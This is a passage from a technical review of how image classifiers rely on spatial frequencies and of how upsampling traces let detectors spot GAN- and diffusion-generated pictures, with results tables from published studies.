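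Park and Kim also added noise to the test images in one narrow frequency band at a time. The ResNet lost accuracy mainly to high-frequency noise and the transformer mainly to low-frequency noise. They infer that convolutions draw information from high frequencies and attention from low ones. Noise in a band can also hurt a network that doesn't use that band, so the test supports their inference but doesn't prove it.

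*Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis* (2022) gives a theoretical argument for the same tendency, with proofs that a stack of attention layers can only act as a low-pass filter. The paper also claims that using several attention heads, adding per-token layers and adding each layer's input to its output all slow the loss of high frequencies, but only by amplifying every frequency equally. This is hard to reconcile with Park and Kim's measurements, in which per-token layers raised the share of high frequencies.

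### Patch size, kernel size and aliasing

Low-pass behaviour in a transformer's attention layers doesn't show that the transformer ignores fine texture, because frequencies across its tokens differ from frequencies in the image. An image 224 pixels wide, cut into 16-pixel patches, gives a 14 by 14 grid of tokens, which can hold at most 7 cycles across the image. The network stores anything finer in the numbers within each token. If every patch of a zebra contains the same fine stripes, averaging the tokens preserves the information about those stripes.

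Patch size affects how much fine detail a vision transformer keeps in its first step. ViT-B, a common medium-sized model, represents each patch with 768 numbers. A 16×16-pixel colour patch contains 768 values, so this step need not lose any information. A 32×32-pixel patch contains 3,072 values, which the model has to compress into 768 numbers.

Wolff and colleagues blurred the test images for a family of OpenCLIP models and found that the models became more human-like in both their errors and their shape bias. Shape bias is the share of decisions that follow shape when a picture combines one object's shape with another's texture. The effect was stronger for models with 14-pixel patches than for those with 32-pixel patches. Wolff and colleagues suggest that small patches make a model rely more on fine texture. But the models with 14-pixel patches are also larger, so patch size may not be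 the only cause.

Kernel size matters for attention as well as for convolution. Park and Kim restricted attention to small windows of tokens on CIFAR-100 and found that 5 by 5 windows beat attention over the full 8 by 8 grid. Windows of 3 by 3 were about as accurate as 5 by 5 on clean images but much less robust on corrupted ones. Averaging over a wider area can therefore improve robustness to corruption, though the test did not measure which frequencies the networks used.

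Convolutional networks usually shrink their grid in stages. A 50-layer ResNet, for example, goes from 224 positions across to 7. If a layer keeps every second value of the row 100, 104, 100, 104, 100, 104, 100, 104, it gets 100, 100, 100, 100. If the picture moves by one pixel, it gets 104, 104, 104, 104. Through this effect, called aliasing, the finest possible stripes become a change in overall brightness, which is the lowest frequency.

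Aliasing lets fine detail reach later layers, but a study of their activations would record it as low frequency. Averaging neighbouring pairs before downsampling can remove this effect. Park and Kim cite earlier studies in which one such blur, 2 by 2 in size, improved both the accuracy and the robustness of convolutional networks. They attribute the gain to averaging neighbouring activations and to a smoother loss during training, so reduced aliasing may be only part of the reason.

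### Convolutional networks and transformers compared

Tests on filtered ImageNet images mostly agree with the account above. In *Improving Vision Transformers by Revisiting High-frequency Components* (2022), ViT-B did better than a ResNet on low-pass images but captured high frequencies less well. The transformers ConViT, Twins-SVT and Swin matched ViT-B on low frequencies and beat it on high ones. They add operations similar to convolution, or grids at several scales, which suggests that local processing helps a network with attention use fine detail. *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022) also reports that low-pass filtering harms convolutional networks more than transformers.

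Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) used noise instead of filters in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*. They made ImageNet pictures grey, cut their contrast to 20%, and added noise in one of seven frequency bands at four strengths. Each band was one octave wide, meaning its highest frequency was twice its lowest. For each band, they found how much noise reduced a network's accuracy on 16 classes to 50%, then fitted a bell curve to the results. A wider curve means that noise can disrupt the network's recognition over a broader range of frequencies.

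Across 76 networks, the curve's width ranged from 2.30 octaves for ViT-B to 5.98 for an adversarially trained 50-layer ResNet, compared with 1.00 for people on the same task. A wide curve means that noise at both high and low frequencies impairs performance, so width does not measure high-frequency reliance alone. The widest estimates are rough because the centres of the seven bands span only six octaves.

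These networks also differ in ways other than architecture. In the frequency search described earlier, transformers could recognise more classes from 5% of the spectrum than ResNets could, so the advantage of transformers also depends on the test.

Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) report results that help compare the effects of architecture and data in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*. They tested 52 models on 17 sets of altered images, including low-pass and high-pass images. On five sets that included sketches, outlines and silhouettes, they measured the error consistency between pairs of networks (0 for chance agreement, 1 for identical errors). The table shows averages over these five sets.

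| Compared with a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet | Main difference | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, an older convolutional network | architecture | 0.66 |
| ViT-S, a small transformer | architecture | 0.53 |
| The same ResNet trained on stylised images | training images | 0.31 |
| BagNet-9, which sees only 9-pixel patches | architecture | 0.28 |

Changing the training images altered the ResNet's errors more than replacing it with a transformer did, except on silhouettes, where all three comparisons gave about 0.7. A restrictive enough architecture can still matter a great deal, as the BagNet shows. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that flexible networks trained on similar data converge on similar shortcuts. Their test did not isolate frequency, so it supports this explanation only for errors in general.

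### Supervised, self-supervised and image-text pretraining

Geirhos and colleagues compared eight self-supervised models with 24 ordinary supervised ones and found only marginal differences, except for three versions of SimCLR, a contrastive method. These did much better than the other self-supervised models on images that were high-pass filtered, low in contrast or had added noise.

To explain SimCLR's better generalisation, the team compared it with networks trained on labels with the same augmentation (random crops, colour changes and blurring). These networks generalised just as well, so SimCLR's advantage came from its augmentation and not from learning without labels.

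Larger training datasets made the biggest difference to accuracy on altered images. Standard convolutional networks trained on 14 million to 940 million images outperformed a small transformer trained on about one million. Architecture also had an effect. Transformers trained on one million images did better than standard convolutional networks, and training on 14 million improved them further. Larger datasets also helped on low-pass images, but people were still more accurate than most of the models.

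CLIP learns from 400 million captioned images, but image-text training alone does not explain its robustness. Geirhos and colleagues found that a 50-layer ResNet trained with CLIP's method did very poorly on altered images. They also found that training an ordinary ResNet on ImageNet labels generated by CLIP did not make it more robust. They conclude that the architecture and the training objective interact.

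Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) mention in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* that pretraining a 50-layer ResNet with 100 million extra images improved its performance but left its shape bias at 0.21, the same as for the ordinary 50-layer ResNet. A larger dataset can therefore improve a model without shifting its reliance from texture towards shape.

### Current image encoders and vision-language models

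The effect of how a model prepares its input can be mistaken for an effect of training. Imagen, Google's image generator, has a shape bias of 0.99 when used as a classifier. It shrinks its input to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes high frequencies, but earlier work attributed the shape bias to learning to generate images. Wolff and colleagues found that shrinking the test images in the same way raised OpenCLIP's shape bias from 0.60 to 0.91, and that blurring them raised it to 0.96. With blurring and no new training, a 101-layer ResNet reached 0.80, slightly above the 0.78 of a ResNet retrained on noisy images in earlier work.

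These figures show that the models use fine texture when it is available, but not that they cannot recognise shape, since the same weights produced nearly human shape bias once the texture was removed. Shape bias can rise without recognition improving, because it counts only the images that a model labels by shape or by texture.

Several studies from 2026 examine the image encoders used in vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. *HAFI-VLM* (2026) measured the frequency response of each layer in three large transformers (CLIP, DINOv2 and a supervised model). Each model's profile was nearly the same on six benchmarks, ranging from texture recognition to reading text. Fine-tuning all of the encoder's weights on a text-reading task did not change this. The encoders have similar architectures, so pretraining probably accounts for most of the differences between them, though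 this comparison does not separate the effect of the pretraining data from that of the objective. Layers can also lose information by storing fewer numbers, so *Beyond Compression* (2026) examines whether the available frequency information changes across layers more than that reduction alone would cause.

*The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM* (2026) removed the top 10% of the frequency range from the grid of image tokens inside a vision-language model. Performance fell most on charts and on reading text, and less on general questions about pictures. This makes sense because letters are small and full of edges, but the filter acted on the variation between tokens, not on the picture's pixels.

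The text prompt can also change which frequencies a vision-language model relies on. *Cross-Modal Attention Acts as a Frequency Filter* (2026) derives a filter from the attention that links text to the image and finds that the prompt reshapes it. The image encoder's own frequency profile could still be fixed, because the text acts later. The paper also notes that much of what earlier work called high frequency falls into its middle bands, where the filter has most of its weight. It cites a 2025 study of LLaVA-1.5, a vision-language model with a CLIP encoder, that reported a bias towards low frequencies on corrupted pictures. Comparing these results with blur tests on classifiers is risky because the band boundaries differ.

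### Augmentation and training recipe

Gavrikov and Keuper compared 48 ResNet-50 models that differed only in training. They tested each network on low-pass and high-pass filtered copies of the ImageNet test images, divided each accuracy by the network's accuracy on clean images, and averaged over four cut-offs. The low-pass filters kept a central square of the spectrum whose width was 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the full width, or about 1%, 4%, 9% and 15% of the frequency components.

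The low-frequency score is the better guide to how much a network relies on fine detail, because a low score means that accuracy falls sharply when fine detail is removed. The high-frequency score measures how well a network can recognise images from fine detail alone, but the network may seldom need that detail when given the complete image.

The table shows some of the results, with accuracy in percent. The attack was very weak, changing each pixel value by at most half a brightness level.

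| Training | Clean accuracy | Low-frequency score | High-frequency score | Accuracy on corrupted images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.2 | 0.63 | 0.01 | 41.1 | 18.4 |
| DINO, self-supervised | 75.3 | 0.44 | 0.01 | 39.6 | 13.3 |
| Stylised images only | 60.2 | 0.56 | 0.04 | 39.8 | 12.3 |
| Added noise | 67.2 | 0.79 | 0.01 | 44.4 | 48.3 |
| AugMix | 77.5 | 0.74 | 0.02 | 50.8 | 31.0 |
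| PRIME | 76.9 | 0.71 | 0.13 | 55.3 | 30.8 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 75.8 | 0.84 | 0.09 | 59.5 | 40.4 |
| Newer recipe from the torchvision library | 80.3 | 0.66 | 0.01 | 50.0 | 39.9 |
| Adversarial, limit of 4 levels | 63.9 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 33.7 | 61.2 |

Training with noise made the network less dependent on fine detail but lowered clean accuracy by nine points. DeepAugment, which distorts images by perturbing a network that redraws them, reduced this dependence more when combined with AugMix's blended copies, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. The combination also raised the high-frequency score, so a network can become less dependent on high frequencies and better at using them at the same time.

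A network can have a strong shape bias and still rely on high frequencies, because outlines have sharp edges that blurring removes. The network trained only on stylised images had a shape bias of 0.81, against 0.21 for the ordinary network, yet it lost more accuracy under low-pass filtering. Across all 48 networks, shape bias and tolerance of low-pass filtering tended to rise together (rank correlation 0.66), with clear exceptions.

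Self-supervised ResNets had low-frequency scores between 0.43 and 0.56, below the ordinary network's 0.63. Gavrikov and Keuper warn that most of these self-supervised methods are old, because developers now design new ones for transformers.

In an earlier study, Haohan Wang and colleagues compared training recipes for an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, tracking its accuracy on low-pass and high-pass copies of the images during training. Mixup, which blends two pictures and their labels, gave about the same accuracy as ordinary training but made the network pick up much more high-frequency content. They argue that nothing in mixup favours low frequencies. AugMix blends altered copies of one picture and keeps its label, so its effect may differ from mixup's. The two studies used different datasets and measures, so their results don't show which of these methods reduces reliance on high frequencies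 more.

Networks trained with small batches, the groups of pictures processed before each update, had higher training and test accuracy. Networks trained with large batches had a smaller gap between the two and were less sensitive to high frequencies. But larger batches mean fewer updates per pass through the data. With 50,000 training pictures, batches of 100 give 500 updates per pass and batches of 1,000 give 50. Networks tend to learn low frequencies first, so some of the large-batch networks may have been less sensitive to high frequencies simply because they trained for less time.

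Batch normalisation rescales each channel of activations so that its values have a standard spread across the batch. In Wang and colleagues' tests, it made the network pick up more of both low and high frequencies. They suggest that it evens out signals of different strength. For example, it would scale up a channel with a spread of 0.04 by 25 times to match one with a spread of 1, which could make a weak pattern as easy to use as a strong one. This fits the theory that networks favour signals that are easy to extract, but the experiment did not test the explanation directly.

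Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, made little difference. ResNet captured less high-frequency content than the older LeNet, AlexNet and VGG architectures, and was the most accurate. Models trained with plain stochastic gradient descent, the simplest of five methods for updating the weights, captured much more high-frequency content than those trained with the other four. Wang and colleagues changed one setting at a time, so they probably kept the learning rate of 0.0001 that suits Adam, their usual method. That rate is usually far too small for plain gradient descent, so the result may be due more to poor tuning than to the method.

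### Image resolution and compression

The training images limit which frequencies a network can learn. JPEG compression divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, expresses each block as a sum of cosine patterns and rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of a fixed step, with larger steps for finer patterns.

JPEG compression can erase faint high-frequency patterns, such as single-pixel stripes that alternate between the values 100 and 104. The strongest frequency component of these stripes in a block has a strength of about 14.5. In the example table of the JPEG standard, which corresponds to a quality setting of 50 in common software, the quantization step for that component is 61, so it rounds to zero. The weaker components also round to zero, and the block becomes flat grey. At quality 90, the step is about 12 and some of the pattern survives. A network trained on heavily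 compressed photographs cannot learn a cue this faint, but it can learn the block pattern that compression creates.

Compression and resizing also affect comparisons between models. Gavrikov and Keuper found that some researchers had prepared the same test images differently. Resizing the corrupted ImageNet images, which already have their final size, removes detail and changes the scores. The software that decompresses JPEG files can also shift accuracy, so Gavrikov and Keuper ran every network on one system with one procedure. They did not vary the compression of the training images, so their results do not show how much training compression changes reliance on high frequencies.

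### Whether lower reliance predicts better generalisation

Gavrikov and Keuper found no meaningful link between the low-frequency score and most kinds of generalisation across the 48 ResNets. The exception was robustness to attack, which rose with the score. This suggests that high frequencies are not mainly misleading, because if they were, networks that lose less accuracy under low-pass filtering should do better on new kinds of images.

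The table above shows no simple relationship between reliance on low frequencies and accuracy on corrupted images. The newer torchvision recipe raised that accuracy from 41% to 50% while barely changing the low-frequency score. Adversarial training raised the score to 0.75 and cut accuracy on corrupted images to 34%. When Gavrikov and Keuper excluded adversarially trained networks, they found a moderate link, with a lot of scatter, between a higher low-frequency score and better results on corrupted pictures, sketches and artistic renditions. Among the adversarially trained networks, some extra reliance on low frequencies improved results on sketches and under attack, but too much made them worse.

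The high-frequency score correlated positively with accuracy on clean, corrupted and artistic images, and negatively with robustness to attack. Gavrikov and Keuper call the correlation slightly deceptive, because generalisation improves as networks start to recognise some high-pass images, then levels off or falls. Most networks also have very low scores. PRIME's score of 0.13 means it recognises about 10% of high-pass images, and a score of 0.01 means a network recognises less than 1%.

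Subramanian and colleagues report stronger relationships from their noise test. Networks with narrower frequency channels had a higher shape bias, and channel width alone accounted for 29% of the variation in shape bias among networks. Width, centre and peak sensitivity together accounted for 51%. Among adversarially trained networks, the same three properties accounted for 66% of the variation in robustness to attack.

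The 66% is weaker evidence than it looks because it comes from ten versions of one ResNet that differ only in the strength of their adversarial training. With ten networks, three unrelated properties would explain about a third of the variation by chance. Any property that changes steadily with the strength of the training would also correlate with robustness. The more robust of these networks had wider channels, which goes against the idea that narrower is better. Subramanian and colleagues still suggest that narrowing the channel might make networks more robust, but they say that their correlations do not establish causation.

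Gavrikov and Keuper repeated the noise test with all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and 1,000 classes. The original 50% threshold gave an implausible width of 11,295 octaves for the ordinary ResNet and many other networks, because their accuracy on low-contrast images was too low even without noise. After they divided each network's accuracy by its accuracy on low-contrast images without noise, the width was 5.67 octaves for the ordinary ResNet and 3.92 for the one trained with the newer torchvision recipe. With this correction, narrower channels went with better accuracy on clean and corrupted images but worse robustness to attack, while the centre of the channel did not predict any of these. Some of the trends depended on including adversarially trained networks, and the networks with the narrowest channels often did not have the best results.

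High-frequency cues may help on these benchmarks only because the test images share them with the training images. Gavrikov and Keuper raise this possibility but doubt that so many different datasets contain the same shortcuts. However, most of the benchmarks use ImageNet's own photographs or classes, and accuracy on ImageNet correlates strongly with accuracy on nearly all of them (0.79 on average), so a network that is better at ImageNet for any reason tends to score well on the rest. Comparing networks with equal clean accuracy but different reliance on high frequencies would separate the two explanations.

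## Upsampling traces in AI-generated images and the detectors that use them

Most image generators compute a small grid of values and enlarge it, often several times, to the size of the finished picture. Each enlargement, or upsampling, fills in values that the small grid did not contain, which can leave a regular pattern across the whole picture. This upsampling artifact is often too faint for people to notice but easy to find in the picture's frequency spectrum, and many detectors of AI-generated images rely on it.

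### Why enlarging a grid copies its spectrum

Without the scaling factor in the Fourier formula given earlier, the row (3, 1) has the spectrum (4, 2), the sum and the difference of its values. One way to double the row's length is to insert a zero after each value, which gives (3, 0, 1, 0). The spectrum of the longer row is (4, 2, 4, 2), the original spectrum followed by a copy of it.

The second 4 belongs to the fastest alternation a row of four can hold. Splitting the row into its waves shows where it comes from:

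$$(3, 0, 1, 0) = (1, 1, 1, 1) + (1, -1, 1, -1) + (1, 0, -1, 0)$$

The small row had an average level but no single-pixel stripes. The enlarged row has stripes exactly as strong as its average level.

Zhang, Karaman and Chang (2019), in *Detecting and Simulating Artifacts in GAN Fake Images*, proved that this happens for a row of any length $N$. (A different Zhang led the 2024 study of perturbations and frequency bands.) The inserted zeros add nothing to the sum, so the spectrum of the enlarged row is

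$$X'[k] = \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x[n]\, e^{-2\pi i k (2n)/(2N)} = \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x[n]\, e^{-2\pi i k n/N}$$

The right-hand side is the spectrum of the small row, which repeats every $N$ steps. The enlarged row has $2N$ frequencies, so its spectrum contains two copies of the small one. In an image, the extra copies appear at high horizontal frequencies, high vertical frequencies, and where both are high. Doubling the size twice puts bright spots a quarter and three quarters of the way across the spectrum, and Zhang and colleagues found such spots in a generated face.

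### What smoothing removes and leaves

In a transposed convolution, a common upsampling layer, the network slides a learned filter over the row to fill in the zeros. A filter that blocked high frequencies would remove the copies, but training doesn't guarantee that the network learns one.

Another common method repeats each value, which turns (3, 1) into (3, 3, 1, 1). This is the same as inserting zeros and then applying the fixed filter (1, 1). The strengths in the spectrum are now 8, 2.83, 0 and 2.83, so the single-pixel stripes are gone.

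The row (2, 1, 0, 1) consists of an average level and a wave with one cycle across the row. Repeating each value gives (2, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1), where the one-cycle wave has a strength of 3.70 and a new three-cycle wave has a strength of 1.53, 41% as much. The new wave is a weakened copy of the old one and produces the staircase shape.

Each further averaging of neighbouring pixels multiplies the ratio by 0.41, so two more reduce it to 7% and four more to about 1%. But smoothing also removes real detail. After four extra averagings, the one-cycle wave is about a third weaker than in a perfect enlargement. Zhang and colleagues note that too much smoothing makes a picture blurry, which also makes it detectable.

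### Detecting GAN images from their spectra

The early detectors targeted generative adversarial networks (GANs), which train a generator that makes pictures against a discriminator that tries to tell them from real ones. Zhang and colleagues worked with CycleGAN, a GAN that turns one kind of picture into another, such as horses into zebras. They trained one 34-layer ResNet on the logarithm of each picture's Fourier spectrum and another on its pixels.

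When trained only on pictures of horses, the spectrum classifier averaged 92.9% accuracy over 14 image categories, compared with 81.2% for the pixel classifier. When trained on oranges, the pixel classifier did better, averaging 70.3% compared with 52.7% for the spectrum classifier. Zhang and colleagues explain that the original photographs of oranges were heavily compressed and had little high-frequency content to contrast with the fakes.

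They also built AutoGAN, a simulator that trains a generator with upsampling layers to reproduce real photographs. A classifier can then learn to tell photographs from their reconstructions without seeing any output from the GAN it has to detect. In a standard test on CycleGAN pictures, the spectrum classifier trained this way scored 97.2%, compared with 95.9% for one trained on CycleGAN's own output and 92.0% for the corresponding pixel classifier.

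Detection depended on the type of upsampling, as the theory predicts. A classifier trained on pictures from CycleGANs that upsample with transposed convolution detected only 54.0% of pictures from CycleGANs that upsample by repeating values, about the same as guessing. Training on pictures from both kinds of CycleGAN raised this to 96.5%.

In *Watch your Up-Convolution*, Durall, Keuper and Keuper (2020) reduced each picture's spectrum to a curve by summing the power at each distance from the zero frequency, regardless of direction. In a small network that shrank photographs by half and then restored their size, transposed convolution produced too much high-frequency power and interpolation (repeating or blending neighbouring values) produced too little. A detector that looks only for excess high-frequency power would therefore miss some generators.

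A support vector machine, a simple classifier, used these curves to separate real from generated faces with 100% accuracy, both on 128-pixel faces from four GANs and on a high-resolution collection called Faces-HQ. On face-swap videos, its accuracy was 85% for single frames. Durall and colleagues report 100% on Faces-HQ with only 20 pictures, but the 80/20 split in their table would leave four for testing. The real and generated faces in Faces-HQ also came from different sources, so differences in processing could have helped the classifier.

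In *Leveraging Frequency Analysis for Deep Fake Image Recognition*, Frank, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2020) trained a linear classifier to separate photographs of faces from faces made by StyleGAN, a GAN that produces very realistic portraits. On 10,000 test images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, its accuracy was 75.78% using the images' pixels and 100% using their discrete cosine transforms.

They then tested the role of upsampling by training three versions of StyleGAN on bedroom photographs, changing only how the network enlarged its grids. The table compares a linear classifier's accuracy on each version with the strength of the leftover copy in the eight-pixel example above.

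| How StyleGAN enlarges its grids | Leftover copy in the example | Accuracy on pixels (%) | Accuracy on frequencies (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats values | 41% | 74.77 | 98.24 |
| Repeats values, then filters with (1, 2, 1) | 7% | 62.13 | 85.96 |
| Repeats values, then filters with (1, 4, 6, 4, 1) | 1% | 52.64 | 84.20 |

Stronger smoothing made the pictures harder to detect, but the last increase in smoothing had little effect on the frequency classifier. Frank and colleagues examined its weights and found that it still used a grid of frequencies. A small convolutional network reached 100% accuracy on all three versions. The percentages in the example are only a guide to how much each method smooths, because the example follows one wave through one enlargement, while StyleGAN enlarges its grid repeatedly and applies learned filters each time.

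The traces also differ between generators. A network with about 170,000 parameters was trained on image frequencies to classify bedroom pictures as real or as the output of a specific one of four GANs, and its accuracy was 99.64%. With a fifth of the training data, its accuracy was still 99.14%, while that of the same design trained on pixels fell from 98.95% to 85.82%. So the frequency representation makes the signal easier to learn, even though the pixels contain the same information.

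### Whether the trace is unavoidable

Frank and colleagues expected their method to keep working, because GANs must always turn a small grid into a large picture. *Fourier Spectrum Discrepancies in Deep Network Generated Images* (2019) reported that the spectral power of generated images stays roughly constant at the highest frequencies, while in photographs it keeps falling. It proposed a detector based on this difference.

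In *A Closer Look at Fourier Spectrum Discrepancies for CNN-generated Images Detection*, Chandrasegaran, Tran and Cheung (2021) argued that the spectral difference is not intrinsic to CNN-based generators. A generator's early layers work on grids too small to hold the highest frequencies of the final image, so they cannot produce those frequencies directly. Chandrasegaran and colleagues therefore changed only the last upsampling step.

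Researchers trained three GANs with the same architecture but different training objectives on 128 by 128 pixel images of faces. They replaced the transposed convolution at the end of the original networks with repetition or bilinear interpolation, followed by ordinary convolutions. Repetition copies neighbouring values, while bilinear interpolation takes weighted averages of them. In 22 of 24 such experiments, the high-frequency curve of the generated pictures came close to that of the photographs. Versions that still inserted zeros produced pictures that differed from the photographs at high frequencies.

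Next they trained the detector from *Fourier Spectrum Discrepancies in Deep Network Generated Images* on each original GAN and tested it on the altered versions. It caught 68% to 99.9% of pictures from versions that inserted zeros and, with one exception, less than 0.5% of pictures from the others. The exception was StarGAN, a face-editing model, when it used repetition. The discrepancy remained in that version, and the detector caught about 52% of its pictures. Bilinear interpolation removed StarGAN's discrepancy and reduced detection to zero.

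These experiments refute the claim that every convolutional generator leaves excess high-frequency power, but they don't show that the altered pictures contain no trace. The detector averages the power over all directions and uses three numbers to describe how fast it falls with frequency. Isolated peaks from a regular grid have little effect on this average. Frank and colleagues used the full grid of frequencies and could still detect StyleGAN pictures made with repetition or smoothing. The detector in these experiments was also not trained on pictures from the altered GANs, so a classifier trained on them might have found another difference.

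Durall and colleagues had already shown that a GAN can match the average spectrum. They added a penalty for spectral differences to the training objective and three 5-by-5 filters after the last upsampling layer. Chandrasegaran and colleagues found that the published code also replaced transposed convolution with repetition. In two of the three GANs, that change removed the discrepancy without the penalty, so the penalty may have been partly unnecessary.

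Upsampling may not be the only cause of the discrepancy. In their study of GAN training, Li and colleagues describe a rival hypothesis, that small filters cannot adjust one high frequency without changing its neighbours. They also cite a proposal that the discriminator loses high frequencies when it shrinks its input, so the generator gets too little information to correct them. Their own tests suggest that at least some of this information gets through. When they replaced the high frequencies of real CIFAR-10 pictures, the discriminator gave lower scores at every cut-off if the replacements came from generated pictures rather than other real ones.

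### Diffusion models

Many diffusion models remove noise from a compressed grid, called the latent, and then use a decoder to enlarge it into a picture. These latent diffusion models should therefore leave traces like those of GANs, even though they are trained very differently. *On the detection of synthetic images generated by diffusion models* (2022) tested whether they do.

Corvi, Cozzolino and colleagues (2023) give the clearest evidence of upsampling traces in *Intriguing properties of synthetic images*. For each generator, they took 1,000 pictures, subtracted a denoised copy from each to remove most of the visible content, and averaged the spectra of what was left. The averaged spectra had peaks at multiples of 1/4 of a cycle per pixel for two latent diffusion models whose decoders enlarge by a factor of 4, and at multiples of 1/8 for a third that enlarges by a factor of 8.

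The spacing of the peaks matched the enlargement factor, as the copying of spectra predicts. For example, if a decoder inserts three zeros after every value, the average level of the small grid reappears as a pattern that repeats every four pixels. The models also differed in their training data, but that alone would not explain the match. Compression and resizing can hide such peaks, and some models reproduce the compression patterns of their training photographs.

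Corvi and colleagues studied GANs, diffusion models and generators that build pictures from a fixed set of learned codes, and concluded that all of them left artifacts. Some newer models had weaker peaks, but their pictures usually still showed regular patterns in the correlation between pixels a fixed distance apart.

The generated images also differed from photographs in ways that do not depend on a regular grid. For a fair comparison, each generator's output was measured against its own training photographs. From 0.2 to 0.5 cycles per pixel, the photographs followed the usual power law almost perfectly, while the generated images deviated from it. The photographs usually had more power at middle frequencies, and the generators reproduced diagonal detail poorly.

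The exception was FFHQ, a collection of face photographs whose spectrum some generators matched closely. These photographs had already been interpolated, which smooths them much as a generator does. A spectral detector can therefore mistake an ordinary resized photograph for a generated picture.

### Detectors that compare neighbouring pixels

Upsampling also affects the differences between neighbouring pixels. Suppose a generator doubles the row 0, 1, 2, 3 by repetition to get 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, then applies a filter with weights 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. Away from the ends, the two pixels in each pair now differ by 0.2, while neighbouring pixels from different pairs differ by 0.8. A smooth ramp in a photograph would have equal steps. This alternation survives the filter because a convolution uses the same weights everywhere.

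*Rethinking the Up-Sampling Operations in CNN-based Generative Network for Generalizable Deepfake Detection* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presents a detector based on this idea. The detector divides the image into blocks of 2 by 2 pixels and subtracts the first pixel of each block from all four. A network with 1.44 million parameters then classifies the differences. The subtraction is a form of high-pass filtering because it removes broad areas of tone.

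The network was trained on pictures of cars, cats, chairs and horses from one GAN, ProGAN, and tested on 28 generators. The table compares its average accuracy, in percent, with that of two of the spectral detectors. Guessing would score about 50%.

| Test pictures | Frank and colleagues | Durall and colleagues | Tan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven GANs and a set of face swaps | 78.9 | 67.7 | 92.5 |
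| Nine other GANs | 47.5 | 60.3 | 93.2 |
| Eight diffusion models | 46.0 | 47.0 | 95.3 |
| Glide, DALL-E mini and two diffusion models | 54.5 | 54.3 | 95.2 |
| Midjourney, DALL-E and three diffusion models | 58.8 | 51.2 | 80.1 |
| All 38 test sets | 56.8 | 56.6 | 92.2 |

The designers of the older detectors had trained and tested them mainly on the same generators, and the detectors did not generalize to most of the new ones. Frank and colleagues' detector was right only 25.4% of the time on pictures from STGAN, a face-editing GAN. An accuracy that far below 50% means the signal it had learned from ProGAN tended to indicate the wrong label.

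The local differences generalised much better, which suggests that they capture something common to many generators. It is less clear that the shared feature is upsampling. Blocks of 2 by 2 pixels did better than blocks of 3 by 3 (92.5% against 89.4% on the first set), which fits with most generators doubling their grids. But subtracting a different pixel of the 2-by-2 block lowered accuracy by as much as five points, more than the change in block size did. In Tan and colleagues' tests, the detector also scored between 75.8% and 88.6% on images from ADM, a diffusion model that works directly on pixels.

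### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

A detector that relies on one generator's pattern can become outdated when the generator changes. To avoid this, Xiao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizable AI-generated Image Detection Based on Fractal Self-similarity in the Spectrum*, look for similarity between different regions of a picture's spectrum. They expect this similarity because a generator builds a large picture from a compact one. The simplest case is upsampling, which copies parts of the spectrum. Their detector averaged 93.93% over 16 GANs and diffusion models.

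SPAI, by Karageorgiou and colleagues (2025), instead learns the spectral patterns of real photographs. *FiSeR* (2026) explains that SPAI assumes photographs have more stable frequency distributions than generated pictures. SPAI first trains a network to restore hidden parts of the photographs' frequency content, a method called masked spectral learning. It then compares its representations of the original picture, the low-frequency part and the high-frequency part. It works on patches and combines the results, so it can handle pictures of any size.

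This approach does not require knowing which upsampling layer a generator uses. However, cameras, editing programs and compression all change the spectrum of real photographs, so a photograph unlike those used in training could be classified as generated.

*Spectral Tail Auxiliary Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) reports that AI-generated images have too much power at the highest frequencies, and attributes this to the nonlinear units in the generator rather than to upsampling. For example, a ReLU unit turns the slow wave (1, 0, −1, 0), which contains a single frequency, into (1, 0, 0, 0), which contains every frequency a row of four pixels can hold, including single-pixel stripes. A generator could therefore add high frequencies without upsampling.

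This explanation must also account for the GANs of Chandrasegaran and colleagues, which used nonlinear units but still matched the high-frequency curve of photographs after a change to the last upsampling step. Nonlinear units can create high frequencies, but later filters may remove them, so the size of the excess probably depends on the generator. The paper reports strong average detection across several public benchmarks. These results support the idea that newer images still contain usable high-frequency traces, but they do not show which trace a particular generator leaves.

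The proposed detector uses the spectrum only during training, when an auxiliary branch trains the main network to respond to the high-frequency excess. The finished detector uses only the pixels. *SPECTRA-Net* (2026) instead keeps frequency as one of four kinds of evidence, alongside the image's content, pixel statistics and spatial structure.

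## Why detectors of generated images fail outside their training data

A detector can score close to 100% on pictures from the generator used in its training and do no better than guessing on pictures from another. The new generator may leave a different trace in its pictures, or resizing and compression may have weakened the trace. The detector may also have learned to recognize differences in file format or size between the photographs and the generated pictures in its training set. These causes often occur together, so it is hard to tell from a low score alone which ones are responsible.

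### New generators with different traces

Early results suggested that one detector might work for many generators. In *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now*, Sheng-Yu Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) trained a 50-layer ResNet on 720,000 images, half of them photographs and half made by the GAN ProGAN. They tested it on images from 11 methods, including other GANs, face swaps and networks that sharpen photographs.

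Average precision depends only on how a detector ranks the pictures. It is 100% if every generated picture scores higher than every photograph, and about 50% for guessing. The detector averaged 90.8% on this measure, and a variant reached 99.1% on StyleGAN2, a GAN released after the team first wrote up its work.

Randomly blurring or compressing many of the training pictures raised the detector's average precision from 72.2% to 88.2% on BigGAN and from 67.0% to 98.1% on GauGAN, two GANs it was not trained on. Average precision fell from 93.6% to 63.9% on the output of a network that sharpens low-resolution photographs, probably because those pictures differ from photographs only in fine detail, which blurring removes. The average over all 11 image-generation methods hardly changed.

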